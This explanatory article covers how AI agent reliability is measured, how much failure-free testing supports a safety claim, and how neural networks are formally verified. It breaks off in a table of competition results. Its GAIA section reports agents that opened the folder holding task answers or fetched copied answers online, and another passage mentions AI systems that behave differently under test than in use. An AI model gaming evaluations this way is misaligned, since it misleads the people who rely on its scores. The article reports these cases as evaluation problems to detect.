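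Outcome consistency has improved little. Claude 3 Haiku fails about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds, and the two are almost equally consistent. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a task and don't always use the same one. Agents also tend to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

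The published figures allow a rough estimate of pass^k for GPT-5.5. Every accuracy figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 78, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five. If so, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in every run and 23 or 24 at least once. Its average of 79.5% would therefore lie between a pass^3 of about 70% and a pass@3 of about 90%.

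Most models scored close to 1 on faults and altered formats, but the fault test was mild. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the researchers' pseudocode, the test software then retried a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in an error the agent had to handle. The high scores therefore give little reason to expect an agent to cope with a longer failure, such as a booking system that is down for an hour.

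Rewording instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where nothing in the environment helps correct a misreading. Princeton University's page on Google's models lists a prompt robustness of 0.69 on GAIA for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its accuracy fell by almost a third when instructions were paraphrased. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.88.

Calibration shows one of the clearest gains. Claude 3 Haiku usually reported high confidence that it had succeeded and was usually wrong, while GPT-5.5's average confidence is close to its success rate. But GPT-5.5's confidence is only slightly useful for identifying which tasks it has failed. Its Brier score was 0.844, only slightly better than the 0.837 it would have received for reporting 79.5% confidence every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash solves 81% of the airline tasks, but its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes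 from failures, is 0.52, barely better than chance. If an airline had clerks check only the refunds for which this agent reported low confidence, it would do little better than choosing refunds to check at random. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

Violations have become much rarer. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, slightly worse than medium. The scoring may be too lenient, because the instructions for the language model that judges severity rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, and the researchers count scores from 5.5 to 8 as medium. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's judgements also have reliability problems.

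The 6% rate on τ-bench and the refund operator's claimed rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 count different things. The τ-bench figure covers every kind of violation, in tasks that people wrote to be difficult. Confirming a rate as low as the operator's would also take far more than 26 tasks.

### How small are the gains?

Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their average overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

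Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks.

On the airline tasks, overall reliability rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. This removes almost two-thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score, so "small" seems too harsh a description of the improvement. Accuracy and reliability also have different baselines. An agent that fails every task has an accuracy of 0, but it scores 1 for consistency and could score 1 for predictability if it expected to fail.

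More than four-fifths of the rise between these two models came from predictability, and part of that follows from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate, p, has a Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is 50% and 0.91 when p is 90%. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one depends on it. Outcome consistency, which rose from 0.76 to 0.83, is more informative.

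The results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back their results), so another scaffold might produce a different profile. Rabanser and colleagues also say that they have not measured reliability in the classical engineering sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For a general-purpose agent, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks it will be given. A refund agent has a narrower job. Its operator has defined what counts as a failure and can record what passengers ask for, so an airline can demand the classical figure and use the twelve measures to help find out what goes wrong.

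### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

An agent that succeeded at every task would also succeed every time it repeated one, and it could truthfully report complete confidence. Someone might therefore argue that developers need only keep raising accuracy, without measuring reliability separately.

Arithmetic partly supports this argument. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it separately is informative. At 99% accuracy, it must be at least 0.96, so measuring it separately adds little.

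In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds at perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" for current agents, which remain far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers write harder benchmarks as agents improve. One imperfect agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify and guard against, while another with the same accuracy fails on a different set in each run.

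They concede more than they need to in their reply. Perfect accuracy on a benchmark guarantees consistency on that benchmark, but not robustness or safety. The agent may still fail when a user rewords the task. It may also succeed unsafely. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so the outcome is right, and a test that looked only at the booking database would count it as a success. But someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut.

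Such failures matter less where a person reviews the output first, as programmers do with coding assistants, than where an agent sends refunds unchecked.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studies the same gap using task length. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work, METR paid people to do software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. It then gave AI systems the same tasks. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which METR expects it to succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

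The 80% horizon is much shorter. In early 2026 the best released models had 80% horizons of a little over an hour, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. So a model that could complete a day and a half of skilled work about half the time was dependable only for tasks that take a person about an hour, and 80% success is a fairly weak standard of dependability.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. It also said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, were not robust. The 80% horizon is probably the better guide for the strongest models, since it should fall at lengths for which METR still has plenty of tasks.

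Both horizons are rough estimates. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model had solved only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. The commenter also suggested that a few odd failures on very short tasks could greatly lower a model's 80% horizon.

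Because a time horizon combines results from many tasks, it also cannot show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same tasks. It complements repeated runs of one task but cannot replace them.

### When the benchmark is wrong

All these figures depend on the benchmark marking answers correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. On the original set, an agent that solved all 26 sound tasks but was marked wrong on the 24 faulty ones would have scored 52%.

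In Princeton University's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original set, which included the faulty tasks, and 71.8% on the 26 sound tasks. Its calibration rose from 0.56 to 0.77, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably across the models. That makes sense for consistency, since a wrong answer key can cause a correct agent to be marked wrong in every run, and its results will still agree.

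Coding benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the most prominent test of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Flawed tests may therefore explain many apparent reliability failures on this benchmark.

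OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which skews scores in the opposite direction. A model that has memorized the published solution can pass even a flawed test, and will probably do so every time. It then looks both accurate and consistent on a problem it might not have solved without seeing it before.

Agents could also find the answers to GAIA tasks. When the Princeton researchers audited their own scaffold, they found that agents could open the folder that held the answer to each task, and that in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. They also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing their final results, but the average scores alone would not have revealed any of them. An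 airline that tests a refund agent on its own past cases should expect similar problems, and should have someone read a sample of both failures and successes before trusting the overall score.

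## How much testing does it take to show that a system is safe?

An airline that doubts its refund operator's claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000 can run the agent on many requests and count the unauthorised refunds. How many tests a system needs depends mainly on how rare its errors are supposed to be. The number is manageable for a refund agent, impractically large for software that could crash an airliner, and somewhere in between for driverless cars.

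### Three divided by the number of tests

Let p be the probability that the agent makes an unauthorised refund on a request drawn at random from the operational profile. If the requests are independent of each other, the chance that n of them in a row produce no such refund is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

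(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The 3/n approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The 95% means that an agent with an error rate worse than 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 requests without an error less than 5% of the time. An agent that gets through does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the airline knew about the agent beforehand.

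A test plan can also allow for a few failures. If the airline accepts one unauthorised refund, the test must be long enough for the chance of zero or one failures to fall to 5%, which takes about 47,400 requests. The table gives the figures for longer tests and how long they would take at 2,000 real requests a day.

| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Days | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
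| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 24 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 32 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 39 | 93% |

The last column shows why an operator with a good agent might prefer a longer test. An agent five times better than claimed would still fail the shortest test almost half the time.

The airline has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 30,000 requests, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 47,400. An agent that errs at exactly 1 in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

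Someone must also check whether each refund was authorised. At five minutes a case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours. If the checkers miss half of the wrong refunds, finding none shows only that the true rate is below 6/n, so the airline would need twice as many requests to establish the same limit.

### Targets that no test can reach

A common target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is fewer than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). By the same formula, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to log those hours.

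Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait was over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They then examined two ways engineers had hoped to reduce the amount of testing needed.

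One approach was to extrapolate from earlier bug fixes. A program fails less often as programmers find and fix its bugs, and a statistician can fit a curve to the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

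The other approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That low figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that testing could easily miss these joint failures. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one, though the true rate would be hundreds of times higher than the engineers had calculated.

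People could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose the airline has a second model check the refund agent's payments, and each model wrongly approves one request in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined error rate of one in a million. But models that learned from much of the same text may misread the same requests, so the pair could be hardly better than either model alone. To measure the pair's error rate, the airline would have to test the two models together.

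Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argued that testing cannot confirm such extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli quote an earlier remark by Littlewood that, even if a system had become this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

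These arguments apply to extreme targets and to systems that run continuously. A flight controller may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of failure on each input adds up over a flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system with only one input a day meets the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. The refund agent is closer to that system than to a flight controller. Its operator can run thousands of simulated conversations at once, and its target of 1 in 10,000 is modest.

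Engineers sometimes choose a target with this in mind. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two protection systems that can respond to an emergency. The primary one, which runs on software, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and the simpler hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. A tester could check either figure at 99% confidence with fewer than 50,000 failure-free demands.

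### Have driverless cars driven far enough?

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the US were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

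Estimating a death rate to within 20% is harder. It requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. But the number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, a contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A company can collect evidence much faster once it has customers, but those customers and everyone else on the road then become part of the test.

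Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has been collecting such evidence. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less common. Their earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

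Waymo also compares well with human drivers in insurance records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers from the same postal areas. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

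The estimated percentage reduction in a single type of crash can be very uncertain because it often rests on only a few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 crashes of some type over a certain distance, and the driverless cars had 2. The estimated reduction is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99%. Splitting the crashes into eleven types makes the estimates less certain because each type includes fewer crashes.

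The human benchmark matters too. Waymo has to report its crashes under a federal order, while human drivers often don't report minor ones, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. They must also adjust for the kinds of vehicles and roads. Each adjustment involves judgement, and in the main comparison Waymo's own employees made those judgements. Chen and Shladover (2024) instead used Uber's drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark, who may be a fairer standard for a taxi than the average motorist.

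*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that files reports under the federal order. If the rate of one type of crash falls by more than average, that type should make up a smaller share of the total. The result is in the same direction as Waymo's comparison, but the mix of crash types cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

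None of this provides much evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers at between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At these rates, average drivers would have around 120 such crashes over 56.7 million miles, which is enough for a useful comparison, but they would have less than one death.

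By February 2026, Waymo had announced 200 million driverless miles. Even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash over that distance, their death rate could plausibly have been as high as 3 in 200 million miles, or 1.5 per 100 million, which is slightly worse than the human average. One death would raise the distance needed to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers from Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes driving on rural roads and motorways.

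Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. But this is an inference about how crashes happen, and a rare kind of failure that usually kills people could raise the death rate while barely changing the number of injuries. There is good evidence so far that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries in the cities where they drive, and it is plausible that they also cause fewer deaths, though the direct evidence for that is much weaker.

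### Adding what is known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation is based only on the miles a car has driven. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had reworked their problem with colleagues, objected that nobody would build a driverless car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it is driven. The better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

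Bayesian statistics can give the probability that a particular system is good enough, which the 95% in the 3/n formula is not. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution, and a convenient choice can make a system look much safer than the evidence warrants.

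Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's questions. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The airline states the bound it needs. Call this b, here 1 in 10,000.
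2. It states how confident it is, before testing, that the agent meets a stricter goal. Suppose it is 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Call the goal ε and the confidence θ.
3. It takes the worst prior distribution consistent with step 2. This puts the whole 75% exactly at ε, because among agents that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to pass a long test. It puts the remaining 25% just above b, because among agents that are not good enough, one that only just misses the bound is the most likely to pass.
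4. It runs n tests. If none fails, Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence that the airline could justifiably have in the bound:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With these numbers, c reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests instead of 30,000. The saving depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
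| --- | --- |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The goal also has to be well below the bound, because otherwise an agent that just met the goal would behave almost exactly like one that just missed the bound. If the airline were 75% confident only that the rate was at most 9 in 100,000, it would need about 185,000 tests.

The evidence for θ can include analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and the quality of the development process. For the refund agent, the best evidence might be an ordinary program, separate from the language model, that blocks any payment to a card not used for the booking. A good record from an earlier agent would count for less if the new one used a different model. Turning such evidence into a number still requires judgement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*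 (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calls this an open problem for Bayesian methods generally.

Even with this method, the most extreme targets require an impractical amount of testing. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that an aircraft system fails less than once in ten billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours would still take about 830 million hours without a failure. The test would be short enough to be practical only if the assessor were nearly certain before it began, and then nearly all the support for the claim would come from the prior evidence.

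The results are also conservative only for the claim they were derived for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that different claims have different worst-case priors. An airline that wants to know the chance of getting through next month without an unauthorised refund has to find the worst-case prior for that claim and can't reuse the one it chose for the failure rate.

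### When a clean record should lower confidence

Both calculations assume that tests are independent, but failures often come in clusters. If the airline changes a fare rule and the agent misreads it, the agent may issue dozens of wrong refunds in an afternoon after months without any.

Salako and Zhao's simple model of clustering uses the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next, λ. The tests are independent when λ equals x, and failures cluster when λ is larger. At the extreme, λ = 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test. A system with x just above 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million, so successes after the first would provide no more evidence.

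This extreme case can matter even to an assessor who thinks it unlikely. Suppose the airline is 75% confident in the stricter goal, as before, but allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The last column shows the results, again for the worst case.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
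| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

When the airline allows for doubt about the test, its confidence in the agent peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. An agent that errs once in 100,000 requests should make about three errors in 300,000, so a perfect record begins to look suspicious even for a good agent. Perhaps the simulated passengers all ask easy questions, or the program that marks the results can't detect a wrong refund. The longer the clean record continues, the better these explanations fit it compared with the one the airline hoped for, that the agent is reliable.

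Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall when assessors started with a complete prior distribution for the failure rate and a 5% doubt about independence. Smaller doubts delay the fall. With a 1% doubt, the refund agent's figure would still reach 95% after about 24,400 tests. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, made almost no difference.

Confidence does not fall towards zero if there is some chance that the system has no faults, because a faultless system would pass every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider it reasonable to assume such a chance for a simple nuclear protection system but not for driverless cars, which depend on machine learning. The assumption would be hard to defend for a refund agent. Even if the airline were 75% confident that its agent had no faults, a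 5% doubt about the tests would keep its confidence from rising above 94%.

A few failures can help build confidence in a system. They show that the tests can produce and detect a failure, and they rule out the extreme case in which every result must be the same. If a long run of successes follows, confidence can approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the assessor's initial suspicion that test results are correlated was too strong, no number of later successes will raise the worst-case confidence above zero.

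A manager who saw 300,000 clean results would have good reason to stop running more of the same kind of test and check the tests themselves. She could plant cases with known wrong refunds to see whether the marking program catches them, or have a clerk write harder requests. She would not have to conclude that the agent was probably bad, because worst-case confidence is a lower limit.

She should also check whether the records show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They found that an assessor whose records don't separate these two kinds of failure can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the records cautiously. A refund agent's records should likewise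 distinguish wrong payments from wrong refusals.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

With language models, testers may be able to learn about failures that have not happened yet. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its output is usually a random draw from these probabilities. A tester with access to them doesn't need to ask a question a million times to see that a harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

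*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, predicts how risks grow as more people use a model. For each query in a test set, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the behaviour they are worried about. They then study the highest of these probabilities. A larger set of queries is likely to include a more dangerous one, and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the highest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size.

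Suppose the highest probability of an unauthorised payment is one in a billion among 100 refund requests, one in ten million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in requests has raised it a hundredfold. If this continued, it would reach one in 1,000 among 100,000 requests and one in ten among a million, so the airline would have a warning before it had seen any wrong payments.

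The forecast is useful because it draws on differences among the tests that the agent passed, which the 3/n formula ignores. But it also assumes that the pattern among the worst requests in the test continues among worse requests outside it. A different kind of dangerous request, missing from the test set, could break that pattern. Jones and colleagues say that they could still check the fit of each forecast, model whether the test set captures the extremes, and add estimates of uncertainty. Without such estimates, an airline should treat a forecast as a warning or a reason to investigate, not as an upper limit on the failure rate.

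They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, so that an operator could update the forecast as real queries arrive. This would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what people ask. But the probability of a wrong payment would be harder to calculate for an agent that looks up bookings and exchanges several messages with a passenger than for a single answer, because many different conversations can lead to the same payment.

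### The assumptions that fail most often

The 3/n formula assumes that the tests match the operational profile, which is the mix of requests the system gets in use. Suppose 2% of real requests involve medical exemptions and the test set contains none. After 30,000 successes, the airline could say that the agent errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the other requests, but it would know nothing about the medical ones. If the agent got all of those wrong, its overall failure rate would be 1 in 50, which is 200 times the rate the airline claimed.

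Drawing tests at random from last year's records avoids this gap, but passengers' requests change. A strike or a new fare can produce thousands of requests of a kind that was rare before. Waymo faces the same problem whenever it enters a new city, since its record in Phoenix is only indirect evidence about a city with different weather, street layouts and driving habits. Some AI systems have also behaved differently in tests than in use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal that.

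**The version stays the same.** Strictly, any change to the model, its instructions or its tools resets n to zero. An operator that handles 2,000 requests a day and rewrites the agent's instructions every week collects only 14,000 results for each version, so it never reaches 30,000. Carmakers have the same problem when they update software while the miles accumulate.

Restarting the testing after every small correction seems excessive, and researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to give some credit for an earlier version's record. This requires evidence that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Such evidence is easier to get for a one-line change to conventional code than for a new language model, whose behaviour may differ in unintended ways. Salako and Zhao's model of correlated tests does not cover updates.

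**A measured failure rate applies only if nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.** It describes what happens when requests arrive by some stable, random process, but a fraudster looks for the rare request that fails and sends it again. Suppose an agent errs on only 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, or about once every five days. If a fraudster finds a request that always gets an improper refund and 50 people use it in one day, the airline pays 250 times as many improper refunds that day as it expected, even though the agent has not changed and the original test was sound.

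Testing the agent against known attacks does not solve this. If it resists 30,000 of them, the formula puts its failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection. People invent new attacks outside that collection when the old ones stop working, and developers have often trained or adjusted their systems specifically to resist the known ones. The 30,000 attacks may also be variations on a few ideas, in which case they provide much less evidence than 30,000 distinct attacks would.

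A tester can search for new failures with a program that repeatedly modifies the system's inputs to get closer to a failure. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can mislead by finding failures too unusual to occur in practice, or by missing real ones because it tried the wrong kinds of input or stopped too soon. A search that finds nothing is useful evidence of how much effort failed to break the system, but it does not give the probability that the system will fail.

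A formal proof would hold for every input it covered, no matter who chose the input. Without a proof, the airline can still limit its losses by having the bank cap daily refunds. The cap works even if the estimated failure rate is wrong.

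## What can be proved mathematically about an AI system's behaviour?

Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a defined set, including the ones an attacker would pick, whereas testing checks only a sample. Neural networks suit this approach in one way, because their weights are fixed after training and their output follows from their input by ordinary arithmetic. But the arithmetic can take billions of steps, and someone has to write the specification in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Writing one is feasible for a network that tells an aircraft which way to turn, but much harder for a network that reads emails.

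### Turning a network into a question for a solver

A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. Much verification research concerns networks that use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

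y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 0.6 whenever x is between 0 and 1. A verification tool looks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives y > 0.6. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample and can confirm it by running the network. If the tool shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property.

The cheapest method is bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron in turn:

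1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is the first output minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 0.6. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. This is impossible because both neurons receive the same x, but simple intervals do not include that constraint. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, but adds that they work well in practice.

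Case splitting removes the looseness. The second neuron switches on at x = 0.5, and on either side of that point the whole network is a simple formula:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is between 0 and 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second neuron outputs x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

In both cases 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property. To show this, the tool has to express y as a formula in x. If it tracked only intervals, in the second case it would subtract a value between 0 and 0.5 from a value between 0.5 and 1, and could conclude only that y ≤ 1. If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 0.4, the tool would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

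### The cost of splitting

The first neuron needed no split because x is never negative. The second could be on or off, which made two cases. Each additional neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so k such neurons produce up to 2ᵏ. Ten give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as what limited earlier solvers to small networks.

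Better bounds can make many of the splits unnecessary. Instead of a range, a tool can use a straight line to bound each neuron's output from below or above. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5. Since ReLU(x) = x here, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof without a split. The choice of line matters. ReLU(z) is also never less than 0, but using that line proves only that y ≤ x, and so y ≤ 1. Leading tools search for good lines automatically, discard every case that the bounds already settle, and split only the rest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

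### Aircraft collision avoidance, then and now

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with the solver described in *Reluplex* (2017), which could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and first solves the linear part of the problem, even if some outputs temporarily don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one by one, splitting a neuron into cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls Reluplex sound and complete, meaning that it never proves a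 false property and would settle every question given unlimited time.

The researchers wrote ten properties, which make 186 questions when applied to the networks. Some took seconds to check, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled more than half of the questions in less than three seconds each.

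A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers every combination of the network's five input numbers in the stated range, which no number of simulated flights could do, but it does not cover a faulty sensor that supplies the wrong numbers.

### What the 2026 competition settled

Eleven teams entered the competition, compared with eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of questions, ordered by network size.

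| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable within a given region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
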